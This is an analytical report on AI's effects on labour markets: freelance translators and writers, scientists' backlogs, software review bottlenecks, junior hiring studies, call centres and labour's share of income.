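A hypothetical example shows why the rate matters. A translator who charges 10 cents a word and translates 400 words an hour earns $40 an hour. If post-editing pays 5 cents a word, she must edit 800 words an hour to earn the same. A good draft may allow that, but with a poor one she might manage only 500 and earn $25. Even at 800 words an hour, clients would have to order twice as many words to fill her day.

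*Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* suggests that the translation market is splitting. Low-value work is under threat, the best-paid work still needs excellent translators, and employment in language technology looks healthy. There are also anecdotal reports of translators leaving the industry and of a shortage of subtitlers. If the shortage is real, buyers still need human subtitlers but are paying too little to keep them.

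A person who mainly checks machine drafts may also lose the skill that makes the checking useful. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that freelancers who depend on AI can get caught in a cycle in which their skills lose market value, the pressure to earn a living leaves them less room to learn in depth, and their skills then lose more value. Testing this argument would take several years of data on the same freelancers.

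### Journalists and authors

Freelance websites handle mostly small jobs, so they are weak evidence about staff journalists or authors with publishing contracts. Official statistics cover more of the industry but do not count writers separately. *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries* (Palmedo, Lutes and Safner, 2026) uses US Census Bureau data on publishing, broadcasting, film and sound recording. Employment in these industries fell after late 2022, while average employment in other industries grew.

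Palmedo and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the fall, which has other possible causes. Hollywood's writers and actors were on strike for much of 2023, and the publishing figures include software companies. The data cover only people on a payroll, which leaves out most authors. Palmedo and colleagues found that the link between adverts for AI skills and employment became more uneven after late 2022. It stayed positive mainly for men, graduates and people in mid-career, and was weak or negative for women, people without degrees, and the youngest and oldest workers.

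### More supply without more demand

When AI makes something almost free to produce, there may still be little demand for it, as in music. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), the streaming service Deezer reports that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and in 2025 up to 85 per cent of their streams were fraudulent. If that is still true, people listening to AI music may account for as little as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams on Deezer.

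Deezer causes part of this gap by labelling AI tracks and keeping them out of its recommendations. New tracks also compete with decades of older music, and many songs by human musicians attract few listeners too. A fairer test would compare AI tracks with human ones uploaded in the same week and recommended equally often. Still, the figures show that supply can grow sharply without most of the audience switching to the new material.

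A comparable figure for text would have to come from a bookseller or news site that identifies AI-written work and counts its readers. The freelance studies measure jobs and earnings, not readership. Much AI text also never competes for an audience, because someone asks ChatGPT for the one document they need. A copywriter can therefore lose a client to AI even if hardly anyone would choose to read an AI-written novel.

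The freelance studies offer only indirect evidence on whether readers would pay more for work they know to be human. In ordinary commercial writing, the most expensive freelancers fared no better than the rest, which suggests that clients were paying for the text rather than its author. Fiction held up better, which may be because readers care who wrote a story or because ChatGPT's fiction wasn't good enough in 2023. To separate these explanations, a publisher could offer the same story to different readers, tell only some of them that a person wrote it, and see whether they pay more. Upwork told Axios that managers trust people, with or without AI, more than AI working alone, though that could change as the software makes fewer mistakes.

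## Researchers and programmers: whether faster work yields more results

Before anyone benefits from a program or a scientific finding, somebody has to choose the problem, write the code or run the analysis, test the result and decide whether to release it. If AI speeds up only some of these steps, unfinished work piles up at the others, and employers may want more people to handle it.

### More ideas than scientists can test

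For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists on behalf of Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. But 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection.

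Checking AI output uses up part of the time saved. Among scientists who save time with AI, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of that time checking. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking has a little over five left.

These are the scientists' own estimates. The survey recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. Backlogs might also have grown without AI, and a long list of untested ideas creates jobs only if somebody will pay to test them.

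One slow stage of research limits the gain from speeding up the others. Suppose a study takes a biologist 40 hours at a desk and 60 in the laboratory. If AI halves the desk work, a study takes 80 hours instead of 100, so she can do 25 per cent more of them. If AI did all the desk work instantly, she could do 67 per cent more. To go beyond that, she would need faster experiments or more people in the laboratory. James Zou, a Stanford scientist whom Hall interviewed, says that the experiments laboratories can automate are mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

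Research can speed up more in fields without laboratories. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that in the study's economic model, AI's present abilities roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical step would raise it up to 15 or 16 times. Anthropic presents these figures as scenarios rather than forecasts. Researchers used Claude mostly for data analysis and writing, and much less for generating ideas and collecting data, the tasks they rated most important in a survey.

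Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use of ChatGPT for research. Scientists followed up on its output after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise.

Choosing a worthwhile question can be a bottleneck too. In *Claude-shaped science*, a guest post for Anthropic, Schwartz (2026) describes using Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations. Claude then found applications for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many were correct but of little scientific interest until Schwartz worked with specialists who knew which questions mattered in their fields.

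### Twice as many code changes at one company

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

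AI's share of this increase is less certain. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. Two other methods gave increases of 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows as people use AI more.

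Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median change grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

Much of the burden fell on reviewers. The number of changes rose 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the number of changes per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, though people still reviewed more than twice as many changes in total as before. The share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. By the end, software reviewed 84 per cent of changes.

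The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some reassurance about quality. But many defects do not lead to a reversal, and code that works now may be hard to maintain later. He and colleagues say that their data do not show the value of the added code.

The company does not seem to have needed fewer people to write code. If total changes rose 3.1-fold and changes per active developer rose 2.1-fold, the number of people submitting code must have grown by about half. Some of that growth came from managers who had written little code before, rather than from new hires.

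### From lines of code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also measured later stages of production. They studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and matched each one who adopted AI with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The table shows output after developers had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

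| Stage | Output as a multiple of its level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between one stage's output and human effort at the next, which means that extra code is a very poor substitute for that effort.

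To see how strong this limit is, suppose code (C) and human effort (H) both start at 1 and count equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

(½ × C^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent. Human effort becomes more valuable as code becomes plentiful. Ten per cent more effort raises output by 4.5 per cent before the code doubles and by almost 9 per cent afterwards, which gives an employer with too much code to review a reason to hire.

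Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app stores. More new apps have been released since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the stores, and a growing share fail to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. Similarly, research by Reimers and Waldfogel, cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that new book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell.

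The two software studies are compatible because they measure different things. He and colleagues did not measure output beyond pull requests, and Demirer and colleagues also found a large increase at that stage. Neither study could measure the full value of the extra code. He and colleagues had no data on customers, and the app stores leave out software that companies build for their own use or sell to other businesses. Counts of new apps also miss bug fixes, which can matter a great deal to a hospital, for example.

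How an employer measures output could greatly affect how many developers it thinks it needs. With AI, 36 developers could produce as many commits as 100 without it, but producing as many releases would take 77. All 100 would stay busy only if customers wanted 30 per cent more releases, which is far more plausible than 180 per cent more but not guaranteed.

Studies agree less on which developers gain most. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 developers in which less experienced programmers used AI most but experienced ones got the productivity gains. He and colleagues found no significant differences between engineers at different levels. Their data run to 2026, when agents could do much more than the tools of 2024, and cover one company that gave everyone generous access.

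### Saved time fills up with other work

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how employees at a 200-person American technology company used any time AI saved them. Ye regularly observed people at work over eight months in 2025, attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews.

In an interview with Counts for the university, Ye describes three ways in which work intensified:

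- People took on tasks that would once have belonged to somebody else, or that nobody would have attempted.
- Work spread into breaks and evenings, because sending AI one more instruction took so little effort.
- People kept several tasks going at once, for example running AI in the background during meetings.

Many people enjoyed the momentum at first but later felt busier and less able to switch off. Willison (2026), a programmer, recognised the pattern and wrote that an hour or two of working this way could use up most of a day's mental energy.

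Ethnography is good at showing how a change happens. Ye could see people start tasks during lunch and ask them why, which payroll records or a survey with fixed questions would miss. But a study of one company cannot show how common the pattern is, and this one had no similar company without AI for comparison. The findings come from research still in progress, and they do not establish whether customers valued the extra work.

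Its implications for hiring are also unclear. The same people did more and broader work, which might substitute for hiring. If a designer uses AI to write code that used to go to an engineer, the company may need fewer engineers, or its engineers may spend more time correcting designers' code. Ye warns that extra effort can become the expected standard and that tired people make more mistakes, so some of the gain may not last.

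### Where people are becoming less necessary

AI companies' own researchers are among the heaviest users of AI, so their work may give an early sign of which bottlenecks will disappear. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the success rate varied widely by task, with agents succeeding at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failing at 75 per cent of the complex coding tasks involved in running models.

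The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that failed or needed help fell from 77 to 54 per cent in seven months. But if researchers handed over 43 per cent more of these tasks than in March, just as many would still need a person. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the rate does not measure how much of their whole job AI can do.

An earlier OpenAI post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), reports that by mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Yet over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks.

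Demand for some human work at OpenAI has already fallen. Several teams used to hold sessions to help researchers fix their experiments. As agents became good at giving this help, attendance dropped, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that by October 2026 AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. OpenAI's 46 per cent is consistent with this because it covers research tasks of a certain length rather than all code changes. Together with METR's lengthening time horizons, the figures suggest that people are still involved in most of this work but AI can do longer stretches of it alone.

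AI has gone furthest in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, a famous geometry problem, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only the year before. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that one of its models found the core of another major result with no human input. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was solved in November with AI's help.

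In these cases AI did the hardest part of the work, which is usually the part left to people in the bottleneck argument. Checking was fast too, with a version of the local smoothing proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, following only a day after the proof. But a biologist with a predicted protein function still has to make the protein and test it in a living system. People therefore look much less likely to remain the bottleneck where a computer can check the answer.

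Mathematicians may still have to choose problems, explain results and find better arguments. Anthropic and OpenAI each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Finding simpler proofs is new work for experts, but universities will have to decide how many people to pay for it.

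### More papers and applications to judge

If scientists can now do in a 40-hour week what used to take 47 hours, their output could rise by about 17 per cent. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) finds only a subtle acceleration in the number of papers so far. Mentions of language models have grown much faster, and appear in more than 40 per cent of the computer science papers in its sample. Some of the saved time may have gone into better papers, and some studies begun with the help of AI may not be finished yet.

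A study of AI and scientists' output that Aidan Toner-Rodgers posted in 2024 should carry no weight, because MIT later announced that it "has no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" (Quanta Magazine, *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*, 2025).

Scientists have reasons to publish more even if the papers are no better. Issues in Science and Technology's *Charting a Course for AI in Science* argues that the sciences reward speed and volume. It cites a 2025 survey in which 58 per cent of researchers used AI tools, up from 37 per cent a year earlier, but only 22 per cent of American respondents expected AI to improve the quality of their work. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls for new ways to sustain peer review and describes validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and funders.

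More grant applications would create more work for reviewers without increasing the amount of science funded. Suppose a hypothetical funder with money for 100 grants receives 500 applications, and three reviewers each spend four hours on every application, for a total of 6,000 hours. If AI makes applications easier to write and their number doubles, reviewing takes 12,000 hours, but the funder still awards 100 grants. Many reviewers work unpaid, so the extra demand for their judgement might not appear in hiring figures.

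Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* that AI tools help individual scientists but narrow the range of science as a whole. A field could therefore publish more papers while investigating fewer questions, which a count of papers would not show.

### Delegated writing and the judgement to check it

The people who check AI's work need good judgement, and writing may be one of the ways they acquire it. Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, uses economic models to make five predictions about academics who delegate their writing:

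1. Cheaper drafting lets authors test more versions of an argument. Researchers writing in a second language gain most.
2. If AI replaces the practice that builds judgement, authors' assisted work improves while their ability to work without it declines.
3. Authors who read an AI draft before forming their own view judge other versions against it and stop searching too soon.
4. Polished prose becomes a weaker sign of good research.
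5. If many authors start from similar AI drafts, a field has more papers to screen but studies fewer distinct questions.

The first prediction depends on how quickly authors can judge what AI produces. In Fourie's example, an economist has 40 hours to improve a paper's argument. A new version takes seven hours to write and one to check, so she can try five. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, she can try 20. She then spends 20 hours checking, compared with five before. Even if writing took no time, she could check only 40 versions.

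Fourie considers the evidence for the predictions uneven. Patterns in millions of manuscripts fit the claim about second-language writers, but they do not measure the quality of the arguments. Studies of hiring and investment support the fourth prediction. Nobody has tested the third on scholars or tested the fifth directly.

The best evidence for the second prediction comes from schools. Fourie cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with almost a thousand mathematics students. Students given an ordinary version of GPT-4 performed 48 per cent better while they had it, but after losing access they scored 17 per cent below students who had never used it. A version that gave guided help instead of direct answers raised performance by 127 per cent and largely avoided the later loss.

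School mathematics is very different from academic research, and an experienced scientist may have less to lose than a student, but future reviewers will come from among today's students. Fourie recommends that authors write their own account of a problem before asking AI to help with the language. This would reduce the time AI saves, and a university that counts only finished papers would have little reason to allow the extra time.

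## What hiring and employment records show

The best evidence on whether employers hire fewer people once they have AI comes from programming. Raymond and Dillon, whose main result appeared in the first section, separated GitHub Copilot's effect on hiring from other changes in the same years.

Measuring AI's effect on hiring is difficult because companies choose when to adopt it. Early adopters may already be growing quickly or cutting costs, either of which would affect hiring even without AI. An ideal experiment would give AI to companies at random, and Raymond and Dillon used the dates of old contracts to approximate this.

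All 5,414 companies in the study already paid for GitHub's platform for storing and reviewing code. In companies of this size, lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers must approve new software. They already meet GitHub's sales staff at scheduled contract reviews, so a review is the easiest time to buy something new. The companies had agreed the review dates before Copilot went on sale to businesses in January 2023, so the dates are unlikely to reflect how many programmers each company planned to hire afterwards.

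Raymond and Dillon compared companies that had reached their review with companies still waiting for theirs. A year after the review, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot and were hiring 7.6 per cent fewer technical workers a month. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole difference comes from the roughly one in five companies that adopted Copilot because of the review. Scaling up the difference to reflect the effect on those companies alone gives the 29 per cent fall in quarterly hiring.

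The 7.6 per cent fall is statistically significant, but the 29 per cent figure is much less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 61 per cent to a rise of 9 per cent. The study is therefore stronger evidence for a fall in hiring than for its size.

Several checks support Copilot as the cause. Reviews held before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring, so annual budgeting is an unlikely explanation. Companies did not hire fewer accountants after a review, as they probably would have in a general hiring freeze. They also had 14 per cent fewer technical vacancies open but filled them no more slowly, which suggests that they wanted fewer people and not that they struggled to find them. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.)

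### How hiring can fall while headcount holds

Headcount barely moved because new recruits are a small part of an established workforce, even among technical staff. The average company in the study had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month. A 7.6 per cent cut in hiring means about 16 fewer recruits over a year, or 2 per cent of technical staff. The estimated fall in technical headcount was 1.6 per cent, too small to distinguish from no change.

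The finding of "no effect" on headcount may therefore not last. Raymond and Dillon calculate that the gap in headcount would reach about 3.5 per cent after two years, roughly the smallest change their data could detect. The implied gap is larger for companies that adopted because of the review. They hired about 16 fewer people each quarter. If departures stayed the same, a year at that rate would leave the average company's technical staff almost 8 per cent smaller than otherwise.

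Adopting Copilot cut companies' hiring of junior software engineers by about 40 per cent, with no clear change for experienced ones. It also reduced the share of junior technical hires going into coding-heavy roles from 72 per cent to 52 per cent. Companies became more selective about experienced engineers too. Those hired after a review had, on average, 1.3 more years since their first degree and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a master's or doctorate.

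AI helps beginners most in many experiments, but this does not necessarily make employers want more of them. Raymond and Dillon suggest that junior programmers often write well-defined pieces of code, which AI can take over separately, while experienced programmers also design systems and work with other teams. This fits the argument about bottleneck tasks, although the broader work protected experienced engineers' jobs without increasing the number hired.

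Copilot was also only one reason for the slump in technical hiring. Such hiring fell by 29 per cent at these companies between 2022 and 2024 (the match with the other 29 per cent is a coincidence). The decline began in March 2022, ten months before Copilot's launch, as American interest rates started to rise. Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10 and 51 per cent of the decline to Copilot, depending on how far they apply their estimate to companies that would have adopted Copilot anyway.

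### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll data cover many more occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores and divided them into fifths.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11 per cent from November 2022, while in the other three fifths it grew by about 10 per cent. Employment in the exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came from slower hiring rather than more people leaving.

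Exposed jobs differ from others in many ways besides exposure. Programmers and analysts, for example, are more likely to work from home and to have degrees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table shows how young workers' employment changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, at companies with records going back to 2018.

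| What the comparison allows for | Relative change in employment, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, though the measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and with all three factors included, the result is no longer statistically significant. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. It also removes a rival explanation if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the adjusted and unadjusted estimates as a range.

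The fall in young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs is also hard to explain entirely as a correction for over-hiring during the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed jobs, their employment rose about 13 points above its earlier level by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the pandemic rise by November 2022, and the rest took employment about 17 points below its earlier level.

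A bigger problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and could have been zero. It was 13 points in ADP's records for a comparable period, but those records over-represent large firms and exposed occupations. If smaller firms hired the graduates whom larger ones turned away, the ADP figures would exaggerate the national loss.

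Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly have Anthropic's Claude do tasks for them. It did not fall in the same way where people mainly use Claude to help with their own work. Higher interest rates or a correction to over-hiring would not obviously produce this difference. It is probably the strongest sign in the payroll data that AI caused some of the decline, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that their results are descriptive and do not prove cause.

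### Companies that adopt AI and companies that don't

If AI is causing hiring to fall, it should fall more at firms that use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, tested this with LinkedIn profiles and job adverts covering 281,111 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for somebody to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025.

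Junior employment followed similar trends at firms that adopted AI and at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall at adopters, and after six quarters was about 9 per cent lower relative to other firms. Slower hiring again explains most of the fall. Senior employment showed no similar change in trend. Adopters' adverts for junior jobs also became less likely to mention tasks that AI can do, but their adverts for senior jobs did not.

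The adopters average 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms, and about half are in information or professional services. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared firms within the same industry and found no sign that junior employment at adopters had been more sensitive to past changes in interest rates. This resolves part of the concern that adopters differ from other firms, but a firm's decision to recruit AI specialists may still coincide with other changes in its plans.

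The timing is also odd, because junior employment at firms that adopted AI began to fall in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, when the software could do little of a junior's job. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, but they have no direct test of this. If they are right, some of the early fall reflects managers' forecasts, and hiring could recover where those forecasts were wrong.

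Danish records, by contrast, show that two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had no detectable effect on the average earnings or hours of workers who used them. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists, accountants and legal professionals. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent in either direction.

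Young workers' employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, even where the employer also provided training and its own chatbot. This is the most direct challenge to the view that AI caused the decline, because the data show which employers were promoting AI.

Three explanations could reconcile these findings. About 40 per cent of Danish workers had used chatbots at work even where their employer did nothing to promote them, so the comparison is partly between workplaces that use more AI and workplaces that use less. A chatbot for occasional questions may also change hiring less than a coding assistant for a company's whole programming staff. And employers that have not adopted AI might still cut junior hiring because of what they expect it to do. None of these explanations has been tested well enough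 to dismiss the Danish result, but the Danish data end in December 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks alone.

The Danish study also found changes that do not show up in totals for pay and hours. Eighty-five per cent of chatbot users put the time they saved into other tasks at work. Users were somewhat more likely than non-users to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did so grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's. AI may have helped them do work that used to be closed to them, or ambitious people may both try new tools and look for better jobs.

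### Studies that find growth

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites a study in which employment at firms rose by 10 per cent in the two years after they bought AI for their staff. The growth came from the firms that spent the most on AI per employee.

Raymond and Dillon's data show why such results can mislead. When they simply compared eventual Copilot adopters with other companies before and after ChatGPT's release, adopters' technical headcount rose by 6.7 per cent relative to the others, while their technical hiring fell by 10.1 per cent. The two figures suggest opposite effects of AI on jobs, but both arose because adopters had hired unusually heavily in 2021 and then slowed down. Firms that spend heavily on AI may likewise have been growing anyway.

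In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) found that employment and wages grew between 2019 and 2024 in occupations where people can use AI most. This is good evidence against a collapse in those occupations, but it shows little about AI's effect because more than half of the period came before ChatGPT.

The evidence on exposed occupations as a whole is fairly consistent and shows no sign of mass job losses. SIEPR reports that unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. In the ADP data, employment of all ages in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6 per cent across all occupations. Young workers make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even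 a large fall in their employment hardly changes the total.

Companies' own accounts don't settle the question either. Brookings warns that a chief executive would rather blame layoffs on AI than admit to hiring too many people. In US Census Bureau figures that SIEPR cites, only 5 per cent of firms report that AI has changed their employment, and as many report gains as losses.

### Employers also rewrite jobs

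Most of these studies give each occupation one fixed exposure score. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) allows exposure to change over time. The study used a language model to list the tasks in 9.4 million American job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025 and classify them by whether generative AI could greatly reduce the time they take.

The average exposure of advertised jobs fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. Employers can lower it by changing which jobs they advertise, for example by seeking fewer copywriters and more event managers, or by changing the tasks within a job, for example by asking copywriters to spend more time interviewing customers. From the third quarter of 2023, changes in which jobs employers advertised accounted for 52 per cent of the decline, changes to the tasks within similar jobs accounted for 39.5 per cent,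 and the combination of the two accounted for the rest.

For senior jobs, about 71 per cent of the decline came from the first kind of change. Junior jobs changed more in both ways at once, so for some beginners, a job with the same title may now involve different work. This could be good news, because an employer who rewrites a junior job still wants somebody to do it. But adverts describe what employers ask for, which may differ from what recruits do. Wang and colleagues also do not show that AI caused the change, and higher interest rates could have shifted hiring away from the same jobs.

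Research that uses fixed exposure scores can err in either direction. If a firm replaces the exposed tasks in a job with others, the job still counts as highly exposed, and its survival looks like evidence that AI has little effect. Brookings adds that several clerical jobs rank high on what AI could do but low on how much workers use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results for young workers with five other measures, so their main finding does not depend on a single ranking.

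### Call centres

In call centres, where work is more routine, worldwide employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, the workforce data company Revelio Labs reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

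The fall is smaller than even one early AI tool might have caused. In a study that SIEPR describes, an AI assistant helped customer-service agents resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour. If every call centre had the same gain and customers called no more often, agents' total hours would fall by 13 per cent. Chatbots that handle whole conversations could reduce those hours much further. The actual fall may be smaller because many companies were slow to use these tools, or because cheaper service led customers to ask for more of it.

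The industry's association in the Philippines, by contrast, reports that contact centres and firms that handle other business processes added about 60,000 workers there in 2025 (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, November 2026). Both reports can be true. Companies in rich countries may be moving work to the Philippines while automating some of it, so jobs gained there may be jobs lost elsewhere. Growth in other business services could also hide a fall in telephone work. The association also has an interest in presenting the industry as healthy.

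### Labour's share of income

American workers are receiving a shrinking share of a growing economy. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times (*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...*, December 2026). That put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Gross domestic income is measured before subtracting wear and tear on buildings and equipment, so this percentage is lower than labour's share of national income.

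Total pay can rise even as its share of output falls. If the share fell from 50 to 49.6 per cent, output would have to grow by only 0.8 per cent for total pay to stay the same. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026).

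Neither figure isolates AI's effect. The share can fall because machines take over tasks, firms gain market power, or high-profit industries grow faster than others. It counts surgeons and cleaners together, so it could fall while demand for professionals rises. It also leaves out the earnings of self-employed people, including many freelancers and law firm partners.

### Where later experts would come from

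The job market for new graduates is already poor. SIEPR puts their unemployment rate at 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. A lasting fall in junior hiring would eventually reduce the supply of experienced people too.

Suppose a profession has 1,000 experienced members, of whom 30 retire each year. Employers hire 30 beginners a year, and each needs five years to become experienced. AI then leads employers to hire 40 per cent fewer beginners, or 18 a year. The number of experienced people stays at 1,000 for the first five years, because earlier recruits are still completing their training. After that, 18 people become experienced each year while 30 retire, so the number falls to 940 by year ten and 820 by year twenty.

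If employers noticed the problem after ten years and immediately went back to hiring 30 beginners a year, the number would keep falling for another five years, to 880, before stabilising. Higher pay for experts could attract more people into the profession, but they would still take just as long to become experienced.

A fall in the supply of experts causes a shortage only if employers still need those people. If AI let 820 experts do the work of 1,000, and clients wanted no more work than before, losing the other 180 would not cause a shortage. Employers who cut junior hiring may be counting on this. The risk of a shortage is greatest if AI remains good at beginners' tasks but poor at experts' tasks, because employers would still need experts while fewer people learned to do their work.

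Each employer might prefer to leave the training to others. Suppose a beginner costs $80,000 a year and does work worth $60,000. The firm loses $20,000 a year, or $100,000 over five years, and recovers it only if the recruit stays. If AI can do the routine tasks for almost nothing, and the beginner's work is therefore worth only $30,000 a year, the five-year loss grows to $250,000. A rival that trained nobody could then offer the new expert a higher salary. Every firm in the profession might want more experts in ten years and still have good reason not to train them.

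Lower starting pay would reduce this cost, and beginners who want the training might accept it. There is little sign of lower starting pay so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious link between AI exposure and starting pay for young recruits, though their data leave out bonuses and shares.

Beginners may also learn elsewhere. Raymond and Dillon found no fall in junior hiring for technical roles that involve less coding, and they point out that smaller companies may hire people whom the multinationals turn away. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a small rise in promotions of junior staff at adopting firms, but it was far too small to make up for the fall in hiring.

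It is too early for the records to show a shortage of experts. In Raymond and Dillon's data, software engineers in junior jobs had graduated on average 4.8 years earlier and those in experienced jobs 8.7 years earlier. The difference is about four years, so the juniors companies chose not to hire in 2023 would have become experienced engineers in about 2027.
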